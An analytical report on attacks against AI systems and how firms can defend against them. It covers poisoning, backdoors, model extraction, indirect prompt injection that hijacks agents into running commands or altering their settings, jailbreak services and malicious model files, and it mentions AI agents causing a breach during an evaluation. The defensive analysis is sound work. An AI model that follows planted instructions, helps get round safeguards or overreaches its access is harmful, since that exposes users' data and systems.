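Brown and Cox accept the use of probabilities but object to relying on a single one, so the two sides are closer than the argument suggests. They propose listing the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. In their example, this method favours defending both targets lightly, because the worst case is then 144,000 deaths, compared with 342,000 under the other option.

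The software firm can do something similar with its table of changed assumptions. Suppose a filter on what the chatbot may reveal costs $5,000 a year and would stop half of the successful attacks, each of which would cost the firm $500,000. The filter pays for itself if the firm would otherwise suffer more than 0.02 successful attacks a year. The estimate is higher than that in every row except the one with the low prior, so the team can buy the filter without settling its other disagreements. If an attack would cost only $50,000, the threshold would be 0.2, and only the row in which each attacker sends 20 emails would justify the purchase, so the team would have good reason to find out how many emails attackers send.

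Scenarios help a team choose which numbers are worth estimating and check what happens after the money is spent. Once the firm has installed the filter, the team should ask what an attacker who wanted the same customer details would try instead. It should then make a new estimate for that route, because the old attempt rates are for attackers who had not yet faced the filter.

For some attacks, the range of plausible rates is too wide to guide any decision. A hidden backdoor in the supplier's model could affect every customer on the same day, and the firm has no reports from peers or test results to help it estimate how often that will happen. The firm can still work out how much it would lose if it had to switch the chatbot off for a week, and whether its staff could answer the emails themselves.

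## How well laboratory attacks and forecasts have predicted real attacks

A team that spends money because of a laboratory attack or a vendor's forecast assumes that real attackers will do the same thing. Some of these assumptions are now old enough to check. For each technique, the time defenders had to prepare is the gap between the first public demonstration and an attacker's first use of it outside a test.

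Both dates are partly a matter of judgement. Researchers often publish a crude version of an attack years before a practical one, so the date of the first demonstration depends on how closely it has to match what criminals later did. The first documented use is only the first that somebody noticed and wrote about. In the table, failed attempts count as uses.

| Technique | First public demonstration | First documented malicious use | Delay | Evidence of malicious use |
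|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion of spam and malware filters | 2004 (spam), 2013 (malware) | Earlier than the research | None | Strong |
| Evasion of image classifiers | 2013 | 2018, face-recognition fraud in Shanghai | 5 years | Strong for the fraud, but the method was unlike the research |
| Poisoning of a model that keeps learning | 2008 | About 2016, Gmail's spam filter and Tay | 8 years | Strong, because the operators saw it happen |
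| Backdoor planted through training data | 2017 | No known case | 9 years so far | None |
| Model extraction | 2016 | 2025, campaigns against Gemini | 9 years | Strong for the copying; the victims themselves identified the culprits |
| Malicious model files | 2021 | Early 2024, files on Hugging Face | 3 years | Strong for the files, but no recorded victim |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | June 2025, malware with a message for AI analysts | 2 years 4 months | Strong for the attempt, which failed; weak for any harm since |
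| Compromise of an AI software package | February 2021, on ordinary software | December 2022, torchtriton | 1 year 10 months | Strong for the code, less so for the motive |
| Theft of paid AI access | No research needed | May 2024 | None | Strong, because victims got the bills |

The delays range from nothing to nine years, so there is no useful general answer to how long criminals take to copy a paper.

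### Evasion and poisoning

Spammers misspelled words and padded their messages with innocent text well before 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and others published a mathematical model of a spammer who adapts to a filter. Malware authors were also disguising files to evade scanners long before Battista Biggio and others showed in 2013 how to alter a malicious PDF so that a trained classifier would accept it. In both cases, the earliest useful warning came from incidents, and the researchers were explaining something defenders could already see.

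Research on image classifiers correctly suggested that people would try to fool them, but not how these attackers would do it. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and others showed that changes too small to notice could make a vision model misread a picture. The criminals who began defrauding the Shanghai tax office in 2018 instead fed its face-recognition system faked videos, and the phishers of 2022 cropped and blurred their images. Protection against invisible pixel changes would have stopped none of them. Older frauds, such as holding a photograph up to a camera, were a better guide to their methods.

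Research did much better on poisoning. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and others showed that someone who controlled 1% of a popular spam filter's training messages could make the filter useless. Around 2016, spammers tried much the same thing on Gmail. Defenders had eight years' notice of the right attack on the right kind of system, which is about as good as a laboratory warning gets. (Tay's users presumably hadn't read any papers.)

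Tianyu Gu and others published the stop-sign backdoor example in 2017, but none of the incidents in MITRE's July 2026 catalogue involves a backdoor. This is despite the 2025 poisoning study's finding that planting one takes far fewer documents than people had assumed. Attackers may see little to gain from backdoors. But victims may also never notice them, so nine years without a recorded case is weaker evidence that attacks are rare than it would be for spam. So far the only warning about backdoors has come from research, and nobody can yet say whether it was useful.

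### Model files and software packages

In 2021 the security company Trail of Bits showed how an attacker could hide code in pickle, a common storage format for model files. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) recounts that another company, HiddenLayer, hid ransomware among the numbers that make up ResNet18, an image-recognition model. The malicious models found on Hugging Face in early 2024 apparently used only the simpler method, in which code hidden in the file runs when the model is loaded. Security companies' research gave the earliest warning, and it was specific enough to act on. Hugging Face had already released a safer format in 2022 that stores numbers and no runnable code.

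The first warning of attacks on AI software packages came from research on software security in general. In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan reported that he had got his own code into Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies by registering the names of their internal packages on public indexes. In December 2022 someone used the same method against PyTorch, uploading a package called torchtriton. The uploader reportedly claimed to be a researcher too, so the first clearly criminal case may have come later, though the package did send victims' files to the uploader. A PyTorch developer who had read Birsan's account and checked the project's own package names could have prevented the attack.

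Ray's users got almost no warning before attackers exploited its missing login. Colter and colleagues date the flaw's discovery to late 2023, and Ray's makers were still disputing it at the time of the attacks.

Forecasters sometimes identify the right weakness but expect the wrong method. In September 2024, Colter and colleagues announced new ATLAS techniques for exploiting the package names that language models invent. Two years later, ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported that TeamPCP had altered the descriptions of open-source packages so that AI assistants recommended malicious ones to developers. MITRE had recognised that criminals could exploit assistants' recommendations, but TeamPCP's method didn't rely on invented names. The software firm's list of approved packages would help against both methods, which is a good reason to prefer defences that don't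 depend on guessing the attacker's exact method.

### Model extraction, from equations to campaigns

In 2016 Florian Tramèr and others copied models that companies such as Amazon let customers query over the internet. The simplest case shows how. A logistic regression takes $d$ input numbers $x$, multiplies them by weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and turns the result into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b$$

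If the service reports $p$, each query gives the attacker one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns. The attacker can therefore copy a model with 20 inputs exactly using 21 well-chosen queries.

No such shortcut exists for a large language model with billions of parameters, so attackers train an imitation on its answers instead. In March 2023 a Stanford team openly used this method to train a small model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples from one of OpenAI's models. Alpaca seems a much closer precedent for what followed than the 2016 paper, and the delay measured from Alpaca is about two years instead of nine.

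Google's February 2026 report described attempts during 2025, including the campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, named three Chinese companies. Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade responses, both of which are useful for training, while MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use.

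The totals average fewer than 700 exchanges for each of the 24,000 accounts, a number many honest customers would exceed. Anthropic could recognise the campaigns only by looking across accounts, where it found repeated prompts, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Resellers made this harder by mixing the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and opened a new account whenever Anthropic banned one.

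#### How good is the attribution?

Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible. It matched technical details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It detected MiniMax's activity before the company released the model it was training, then compared the timing with MiniMax's published plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might switch that fast, but probably not through thousands of fake accounts.

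Outsiders can't check the logs, however, and Anthropic had a reason to publicise the case, because it used the same announcement to argue for controls on chip exports to China. None of the three accused companies had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest answers. OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek, but it keeps its own logs, so its account supports at least one of the three accusations.

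#### From 100,000 prompts to 100 million

By September 2026 Google was describing much larger campaigns. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some exceeded 100 million prompts and covered text, images, audio and video. *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* (Morris) also refers to "some" campaigns, while ITmedia mentions one such campaign. All three were summarising the same report, so they differ in wording and are not conflicting first-hand accounts.

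Google's February figure covers one campaign with a narrow aim, which Google never said was the largest, so the figures don't establish that extraction grew a thousandfold in seven months. Some of the increase may also be extraction that rivals' defences diverted to Gemini. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* cites people with direct knowledge who say that Chinese developers turned to Gemini because Anthropic and OpenAI had made copying harder.

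Researchers were the first to warn that copying was possible, but the first useful information about who was doing it and what they wanted came from the providers' own logs.

Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said in February that cloning attempts could become more common at other firms as they build AI systems on their own sensitive data, according to Android Authority's *Can you clone Gemini by asking it enough questions?* (2026). The healthcare organisation lost its model in a break-in, so its case doesn't show whether cloning by query has spread.

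### Prompt injection, from paper to misuse

In September 2022, users of a Twitter bot built on a language model found that they could make it abandon its task by typing new instructions. The name "prompt injection" dates from that month. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and others described indirect prompt injection. They hid text in a web page that got Microsoft's Bing Chat to try to extract personal details from the person reading the page. They also anticipated data theft, injections that spread from one assistant to another, and attacks through email.

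More than two years passed before anyone caught an attacker trying this. The first two known attempts both failed. One was the malware with a message for AI analysts, which Check Point described in June 2025, and the other was the Amazon Q extension in July.

The first harmful use is hard to identify. TeamPCP's DUSTMAKER is one candidate, but no published figure shows how often its text made AI scanners give up. The settings it planted more plausibly caused harm, but an assistant that follows its own settings file hasn't really been tricked by anything it read. The altered package descriptions are probably the best candidate, because ITPro reports that assistants recommended the malicious packages, though it names no victims. None of these cases involves an office assistant that leaked somebody's mail.

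Researchers correctly predicted how the attacks would work but, so far, not who the victims would be. One plausible reason is that TeamPCP was already breaking into software projects, so it could get malicious text to an AI tool without writing a convincing email. Developers' machines also hold keys that the gang knew how to sell. Defenders who had read only the papers would have protected their email first. Threat intelligence was the first useful guide to which tools attackers would choose, though researchers had given the general warning three years earlier.

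False alarms complicate any count of prompt injection attempts on the open web. When Google searched pages for phrases such as "if you are an AI", most of the results were harmless writing about prompt injection, so Google used a language model to sort them.

### Theft of AI access

Adversarial research did not predict that criminals would run language models on stolen cloud accounts, an attack that has produced some of the clearest losses. When Sysdig described the attack in May 2024, criminals had already spent years using stolen accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the victims' expense. Records of those incidents were the earliest useful warning. Once cloud companies were renting out expensive models, a defender could have predicted from the records that thieves would run those models too, although few people seem to have read them that way.

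Attackers have a fairly clear motive for stealing access to AI models. Help Net Security quotes Google's view that the price of good models and computing power is a main obstacle for criminals who want to use AI, and stolen access removes that obstacle. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026), a botnet used leaked credentials to make millions of requests to language models in about a day before somebody revoked the credentials.

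Mitchell reports that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled during 2026, and that some password-stealing programs now look for coding assistants' configuration files, which may contain keys in plain text. Attackers also use stolen credentials for extraction, as they did in some of the campaigns against Gemini. The software firm has 300 developers with such configuration files on their machines, and it could move the keys somewhere safer this week without waiting for a forecast.

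### Forecasts for 2026

Google's experts publish a forecast every November. *Preparing for Threats to Come* (Greenberg, 2025) presents the forecast for 2026, which calls prompt injection a critical and growing threat and predicts "a significant rise in targeted attacks on enterprise AI systems."

The expected rise probably happened. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen a state-backed group attack AI products directly, but by November it had described the suspected North Korean tampering with Claude Code. The extortion cases occurred between those dates, and ITmedia reports that thefts of companies' models, prompts and AI research increased in the second quarter. Google gave no count for 2025, though, so there is no baseline for judging whether the rise was "significant". Nearly all of this evidence also comes from Google, which is in effect assessing its own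 forecast.

On the evidence so far, Google correctly predicted that attackers would target companies' AI, but its prediction that they would do so through targeted prompt injection is unproven. Most of the documented attacks used stolen keys, malicious packages or ordinary break-ins. TeamPCP did plant text for AI tools to read, but it spread that text through public software to whoever installed it, so the attack was hardly targeted. Google's forecast would also be hard to refute. Help Net Security's *Google says 2026 will be the year AI supercharges cybercrime* (2025) summarises it as saying that prompt injection attacks are becoming easier to launch and harder to detect, so a year with few detections would fit the forecast as well as a year with many.

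Greenberg's summary doesn't mention model extraction or the theft of AI accounts, two of the attacks on AI that Google itself later documented best.

#### Other forecasters

In September 2024, Colter and colleagues at MITRE listed four emerging threats to AI systems, so their warnings have had longer to come true. One was jailbreaking, and by that December the Storm-2139 group was selling a way around the safeguards on Microsoft's hosted models. Another was malware hidden inside models, which criminals had already tried in a simpler form. The third was membership inference, which MITRE still rated Feasible in July 2026 and which victims would be unlikely to notice. The fourth was the removal of safeguards from models whose parameters anyone can change. This threat matters mainly because of what criminals then do with the model, so it is a poor test of predictions about attacks on AI systems.

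Trend Micro's *Key Takeaways for Business Leaders* predicted that AI would become a new point of compromise in 2026, because attackers who manipulate an agent can move data or change who has access. The North Korean case and DUSTMAKER both roughly fit this forecast. It was more useful than Google's in one respect, because it focused on what agents can do instead of on a single method of attack.

TechTarget's *News brief* (2026) quotes Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, as predicting that an agentic AI deployment would cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals. OpenAI's agents did cause a public breach at Hugging Face, but this happened during an evaluation, which is arguably not a deployment, and the breach alone doesn't show whether anyone was dismissed. Even if the prediction clearly came true, it would be weak evidence about attackers, because an accident with no attacker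 would satisfy it.

IBM's *Cybersecurity trends* forecast major incidents in which companies lose intellectual property through AI tools that employees use without permission. That could happen without an attack, for example when an employee pastes source code into a chatbot. IBM also writes that 13% of companies reported an AI-related security incident in 2025, but if that figure comes from its annual breach study, it covers only companies that had a breach.

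*2026 Security Predictions*, a collection of vendors' views from Digital IT News, includes a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike most others. The forecast was that the first major "memory exhaustion attack" would come in the second quarter of 2026, with attackers flooding an AI system until sensitive data spilled into badly protected storage. No incident in MITRE's July release resembles this, so the forecast was probably wrong, but MITRE adds cases late, so it is too early to be sure.

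Vendors have begun to review their own predictions. The security company Fortinet expected automation and specialisation to help criminals expand, and Manky (2026), in *AI, trusted access, criminal services are changing the outlook for defenders*, reports that events in 2026 supported this. The prediction is so broad that almost any year would probably have supported it. Manky usefully distinguishes abilities that researchers have demonstrated from those that criminals are using, and warns that what criminals advertise doesn't always work. Palo Alto Networks is more candid about timing. In *Cybersecurity in 2026* (2026), it admits that the speed and impact of new technology are much harder to foresee than its direction, and that changes in the first half of the year left many people catching up.

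### Why the record is hard to score

#### Cases chosen in hindsight

Most of the techniques in the table are there because attackers eventually used them. Researchers have published thousands of papers on attacks, and nobody lists the attacks that criminals ignored. The table therefore makes laboratory attacks look like better predictors than they are, and makes the delay between publication and real use look shorter.

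The size of this second error is easy to illustrate. In six rows of the table, attackers used a technique after researchers had demonstrated it. The delays add up to about 29 years, an average of just under five. Now include two techniques with no known use, backdoors (nine years) and membership inference (ten years since its first demonstration in 2016). If every technique has the same constant chance of adoption each year, the best estimate of the average delay is

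$$\frac{\text{all years waited, used or not}}{\text{number of techniques used}} = \frac{29 + 9 + 10}{6} = 8 \text{ years}$$

Ten more unused techniques, each five years old, would raise the estimate to about 16. Assuming a constant chance is crude, since an easy attack on email is surely more tempting than membership inference, but leaving out unused techniques clearly makes the estimate too low. Three and a half years without a confirmed hijacking of an office assistant should also give the email company little reassurance, because criminals took eight or nine years to adopt some techniques.

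#### Vague forecasts

A forecast needs a probability, a deadline and an event specific enough that two people would agree on whether it happened. Forecasters can then calculate a Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the software firm gives a 70% chance that, by the end of 2027, some named business will confirm that a planted instruction made its chatbot leak customer data. The firm scores 0.09 if that happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. One result is weak evidence of the firm's accuracy, but after 30 or 40 forecasts at 70%, it could check whether about 70% of the events happened.

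None of the forecasts for 2026 gives a probability, but a later one does give a date. IT-Online's *Security threats to look out for in 2027* (2026) reports that the security company TrendAI expects that, by the end of 2027, criminal markets will price compromised systems by the AI access they provide. Comparing the prices of similar machines listed with and without AI keys in January 2028 could test this. The higher prices that Google found in 2026 were for AI accounts sold on their own, so they don't settle the question.

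#### Defences that worked

A good forecast can look wrong because people acted on it. If companies screen their email because of a forecast and no assistant leaks anything, the forecaster appears to have exaggerated. Google says it keeps improving the defences in Workspace, its office software, against indirect prompt injection, which it doesn't expect to solve once and for all. A year with few successful attacks on Gmail users could therefore reflect Google's work as easily as criminals' lack of interest.

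Scoring forecasts on attempted attacks instead of successful ones partly solves this problem. Google says it recognised the 100,000-prompt campaign in real time and protected Gemini's full reasoning. A forecaster who had predicted attempts to copy that reasoning would have been right, regardless of what the attackers obtained. Scoring attempts doesn't help with attackers who never try because they expect to fail.

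#### Attacks still unseen

Some predictions that look false today may already have come true, because attacks can take a long time to become public, as those of UNC6508 and Storm-2139 did. A forecast for 2026 scored in December 2026 will therefore tend to look less accurate than it is, especially if it concerned spies. The fairest method is to give a provisional score at the end of the year and a final one two or three years later. Even the final score won't settle a prediction about quiet theft through an email assistant if the victims didn't keep the logs that would show it.

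## Turning the assessment into detection, response plans and shared warnings

When a warning arrives, the software firm's security team has days to work out whether the attack could reach the firm, which logs would record it, and how to respond if it appears in them. The firm can't wait two or three years to learn whether a forecast was right.

### From a warning to a detection rule

Microsoft (2026) published one such warning in August, after investigating break-ins at three kinds of AI server: the LiteLLM gateway; RAGFlow, which lets a model search a company's documents; and Kestra, which runs automated tasks. Suppose the firm's chatbot and coding assistant both send requests through a LiteLLM gateway on one of its own servers.

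The team should first check whether the attack could reach that gateway. Microsoft concluded that the attackers had probably come in through a gateway open to the internet by combining two flaws. One lets a logged-in user run commands on the server, and the other can let an outsider skip the login. A fix for the first had been available since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. If the firm has installed the fix and closed the gateway to outsiders, this attack probably can't get in now. The logs are still worth searching because somebody may have got in earlier.

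Once inside, the attackers read the gateway's environment, a list of settings a program receives when it starts. On a LiteLLM gateway, these can include the keys to model suppliers and the password to the gateway's database. The attackers used the database password to copy more keys. They also prepared the server to mine cryptocurrency and added a login key so they could come back.

A gateway passes requests along, so it rarely needs to open a command shell. Servers can log every program that starts, which program started it and the full command. Microsoft published several searches for such logs, and the main one reports any event that meets three conditions:

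1. LiteLLM, RAGFlow or Kestra started the new program.
2. The new program is a command shell, a download tool or Python.
3. The command contains a term that suggests theft or hidden code, such as the location of the environment file.

The third condition prevents false alarms from routine maintenance, but it lets some attacks go undetected. In the Kestra case, the attackers opened a shell and downloaded a mining program, which they could do without using any of the listed terms.

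The team can test the rule on old logs and on staged attacks. Suppose it runs the rule on the past month's logs without the third condition and gets 40 alerts, 37 of them from one nightly backup script. It can exclude that exact script and keep the broader rule. Next, it puts fake keys on a copy of the gateway and steals them in ten ways. If the rule catches seven, the method used earlier for the chatbot's success rate gives a detection rate of about 67%, with a 90% range from 44% to 86%. This estimate applies only to the kinds of theft the team thought of.

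This rule would catch the RAGFlow attackers' method only during installation. They altered the application to send them each new supplier key when someone enters it. Sending the key doesn't require a new program to start, so the team would also need to log outgoing connections. That log might also have given an early warning, because the server had contacted an unfamiliar address several days before the attackers ran any code on it.

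A detection rule can quickly become outdated. On 21 October, somebody published a malicious version of LiteLLM, in the second such attack on the project that year. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. On a developer's laptop, the gateway would not have started the malicious program, so the rule's first condition would not have been met. Pinning exact versions would have protected the firm, unless it updated to the new release that day.

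Microsoft doesn't say how common the August attacks were, and it sells products that detect them. But eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz ran decoys for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and other AI services. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a hijacked LiteLLM gateway that Darktrace, another security company, caught mining cryptocurrency in June. Wiz and Darktrace also sell security products, but each had its own evidence.

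### Indicators and near matches

Microsoft also listed network addresses and file fingerprints from the attacks. These are easy to search for but may soon go out of date. In the mining campaign that Tom's Hardware describes, infected servers found their controller by decoding four words in a poem on a public website. The attackers changed the poem 11 times, each time pointing to a different controller, so a firm that had blocked only the first address would have missed the other 11. Installing the April fix would have been a much better defence, because the attackers probably got into LiteLLM servers through the command flaw that Microsoft described.

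Some indicators are specific to AI systems. Krawczyk and colleagues list the fingerprints of four malicious files from two Hugging Face repositories, along with the repositories' names and an associated network address. They say such lists have very limited coverage, and suggest adding signs such as suspicious model parameters and altered training scripts. Query patterns can also be indicators. For example, Anthropic recognised copying by its repeated prompts and synchronised timing. The software firm can't see its supplier's traffic, but it could look for a customer who sends the firm's chatbot 200 slightly different requests for somebody else's account.

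The usual fingerprint of a file is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. SHA-1, which was used for the four fingerprints, produces a 160-bit hash. Changing one character in the file changes about half of those bits, so the new hash looks unrelated to the old one. An exact match is strong evidence that two files are the same, but an attacker can avoid a match by adding a space to a comment.

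Similarity hashing gives similar files similar codes. For some methods, a program compares two codes, $a$ and $b$, by counting the positions where their bits differ, which is called the Hamming distance:

$$d(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i - b_i|$$

The codes 10110010 and 10100010 differ in one position, so their distance is 1. A defender chooses a threshold and examines any file whose distance from a known malicious file is below it. Krawczyk and colleagues describe methods from malware analysis that summarise a file's raw contents, and "deep hashing", which first extracts features such as a model's parameters or architecture. Fast methods can scan files as they arrive, while richer comparisons are better suited to later investigation.

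The review presents these as methods to adapt for AI, which is particularly difficult for model files. If an attacker adds two kilobytes of malicious code to a copy of a popular two-gigabyte model, the code makes up only a millionth of the file. The copy is almost identical to the harmless original, so a search for files similar to the copy will also find the original. If the attacker puts the same code in a different model, the two malicious files may hardly resemble each other. A scanner would work better if it separated the runnable code from the model's parameters and compared only the code.

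False alarms are also a problem when malicious files are rare. Suppose a site holds a million models, 100 of them malicious. A scanner that catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 12 will be correct.

The firm would face the same problem with a filter for planted instructions in emails, and to measure it, the firm needs harmless examples as well as attacks. Public test collections vary widely in quality. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the security company HiddenLayer recommends a collection of 5,000 samples, 60% of them harmless, but does not recommend a collection of 602,000 unlabelled samples. Attacks that people typed into chatbots may also look different from an emailed complaint about a late delivery, so the firm should test the filter on its own customers'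 emails.

### Defending the steps that attacks share

Attackers can change their addresses, files and wording, so it helps to find a step they can't easily avoid. In February, MITRE (2026) looked for such steps in four cases involving the OpenClaw assistant. Its analysts broke each case into techniques from the ATLAS catalogue and drew them as a graph of the routes through the system.

| Date of case | Way in | What followed |
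|---|---|---|
| 25 January | A control panel open to the internet | The researcher read stored passwords and used the chat window to gain full control of the agent's container |
| 26 January | A poisoned add-on | A hidden prompt led the agent to run code on the user's machine |
| 1 February | A malicious link | The researcher changed the agent's settings, then ran commands outside its protected environment |
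| 3 February | Instructions hidden in a web page | The agent ran a script that planted lasting instructions in its future prompts |

The attacks begin in different ways, but all end with code or commands running on a machine. MITRE found that prompt injection, use of the agent's tools and changes to its settings were common across the cases. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such shared steps "chokepoint techniques".

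Defending a chokepoint is a good choice when nobody knows which attack will come next. Suppose a defender can either completely block one of the four ways in or stop 70% of attempts to make the agent run commands. If attackers use all four equally often, blocking one stops 25% of attacks. If the defender correctly guesses that 60% of attacks will come through web pages, blocking web pages stops 60%. Stopping commands prevents 70% of attacks in both cases, as long as it works equally well for every way in. Blocking one way in is better only if the defender is confident that more than 70% of attacks will use it.

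This reasoning holds only if attackers can't avoid the shared step. A thief who wants to read someone's mail may not need to run any commands, because the agent can already open the mailbox. The shared step is different for the firm's support chatbot, where any attack that uses the chatbot to steal another customer's details has to make it look up the wrong account. The firm could write ordinary software that lets the chatbot open only the logged-in customer's account, which would work however the attacker worded the email.

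MITRE's analysis is less useful as a guide to what criminals prefer. Its analysts treat the most frequent techniques as the most likely vulnerabilities, but researchers carried out all four attacks. Defending a chokepoint still makes sense because the attack routes meet there, however often each one is used.

Later events support at least one of MITRE's choices. In February its analysts identified changing an agent's settings as a common technique, and from April TeamPCP's DUSTMAKER was changing the settings of coding assistants. But MITRE had listed defences against the technique as "still under investigation", so a team that acted on the report straight away would have had to devise its own. One option is to store the settings where the agent can't change them and raise an alert whenever anyone changes them.

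MITRE published its analysis six days after the last of the four cases. In May, Cunningham and Dotter announced that their project had helped produce the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, which is meant to get guidance to defenders soon after a major event. The project also wrote guidance and code for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. Testers can choose which model to attack, so the software firm could run the same test before and after its supplier changes the model. As of May, the code had not been released publicly, but a release was planned.

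### A response plan for the software firm

If the firm's defences fail, somebody will have to make decisions in a hurry, so a short plan is best:

1. The engineer on call may switch off the chatbot or coding assistant without asking anyone. Two named colleagues may do it if the engineer doesn't answer within ten minutes.
2. Cut off the assistant's tools first. If that doesn't stop the suspicious activity, switch the assistant off.
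3. Cancel every key the affected system could reach, and try each old key to check that it no longer works.
4. Copy the evidence before restarting or deleting anything.
5. Rebuild the system from a clean copy, and only then give it new keys.
6. Warn the model's supplier, affected customers and firms that run the same software.

The engineer needs authority to shut down the chatbot on weak evidence. If a needless shutdown costs $2,000 in staff time, and shutting down during a real attack would prevent half of a $500,000 loss, a shutdown is worthwhile when the chance of a real attack is above 0.8%. The threshold shouldn't be much lower, because staff will start to ignore frequent false alarms, and an attacker could trigger them deliberately to keep the chatbot offline.

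The October attack on LiteLLM shows why somebody must check that the old keys no longer work. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, LiteLLM's staff accidentally published a master key in May, noticed the mistake and flagged the key for cancellation. Nobody cancelled it, and an attacker used it on 10 October. Within about four and a half hours of the malicious release, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach. The firm should therefore aim to cancel its own keys within an hour or two.

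In the last technical steps, rebuilding the system comes before replacing its keys. The system in the RAGFlow case sent attackers each new key that somebody entered, so replacing the keys first would have given them the new ones too.

The evidence should include the incoming message, the model's reply, each tool the assistant used and what it sent to that tool, the model version, and the server's process and connection logs. The firm should keep copies in an account that its developers can't change, because the October attacker used an engineer's account to delete records of the malicious release. It should also remove passwords and keys from the logs. LiteLLM found that Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in its replies, so a log of those replies can contain working credentials.

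Twice a year, the team could email a planted instruction to a test copy of the chatbot that holds a fake customer account. It should time how long staff take to notice, switch off the chatbot and cancel its keys. The engineer on call should be unreachable in one rehearsal, and one of the logs should be missing in another.

The plan will go out of date, so the firm should decide in advance which events require a revision.

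| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A technique moves from Demonstrated to Realized in ATLAS, or an intelligence report describes its first real use | Check whether the firm's logs would show it, and revise the estimated attempt rate |
| The assistant gets a new tool or access to more data | Repeat the expert test and update the list of keys to cancel |
| The supplier changes the model | Rerun the automated tests |
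| The US government lists a flaw in the firm's software as one that attackers are using | Install the fix and search old logs for earlier break-ins |
| A rehearsal or alert reveals a missing log or an unclear responsibility | Correct it that week |

The government list would have helped with the LiteLLM command flaw, because the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to it in June, two months before Microsoft's report.

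### Sharing warnings between organisations

A firm can also be a victim without noticing. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) describes an archive from the March attack on LiteLLM. The security company Hudson Rock linked files in the archive to 2,488 corporate domains and began warning the organisations. Many other files contained passwords or keys but nothing to identify the owner, so some firms may never be warned.

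MITRE launched a scheme called AI Incident Sharing in 2024. Trusted contributors submit incidents and receive anonymised accounts of incidents that others have submitted. Colter and colleagues explain that useful reports cover the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. The scheme uses STIX, a standard format for threat information that security software can read. In its February report on OpenClaw, MITRE was still asking people to use the scheme.

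CISA (2025) announced a playbook of voluntary procedures for sharing information about AI threats with government and industry. Smith (2025), in *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community*, notes that the playbook also lists what the agency might do with the information, which could help a firm decide whether to report.

In July 2025 the White House also called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Other industries already have such centres, where members exchange warnings. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that the AI centre was still under discussion in February 2026, and that a senior CISA official knew of no completion date. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a response from the technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, proposes using the existing centres. This makes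 sense for attacks like those on LiteLLM, because the victims include banks and manufacturers as well as AI companies. A separate centre might be more useful for attacks on models themselves, which few other industries understand.

CISA's future role is also unclear. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports that the agency has been absent from public discussion of the new task force. Experts told him that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

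Model developers can share information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed to do so in 2025. The software firm only buys access to models, so it would have to rely on its supplier to pass on anything relevant.

A newer federal scheme, Gold Eagle, has a different purpose, though it is described as an AI clearinghouse. It sorts reports of software flaws that people find with the help of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. A newly found flaw in LiteLLM could qualify, but an email that hijacked the firm's chatbot probably wouldn't.

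### The case for compulsory reporting

These schemes are voluntary, and a victim has little financial reason to take part. Suppose reporting an attack costs the victim $50,000 in legal fees and lost business, while the warning saves each of 100 similar firms $2,000. Reporting leaves the firms as a group $150,000 better off, but the victim loses $50,000 and may well keep quiet. A legal duty to report could correct this and would also help fill the gaps in the incident record, especially if firms had to state how many AI systems they run.

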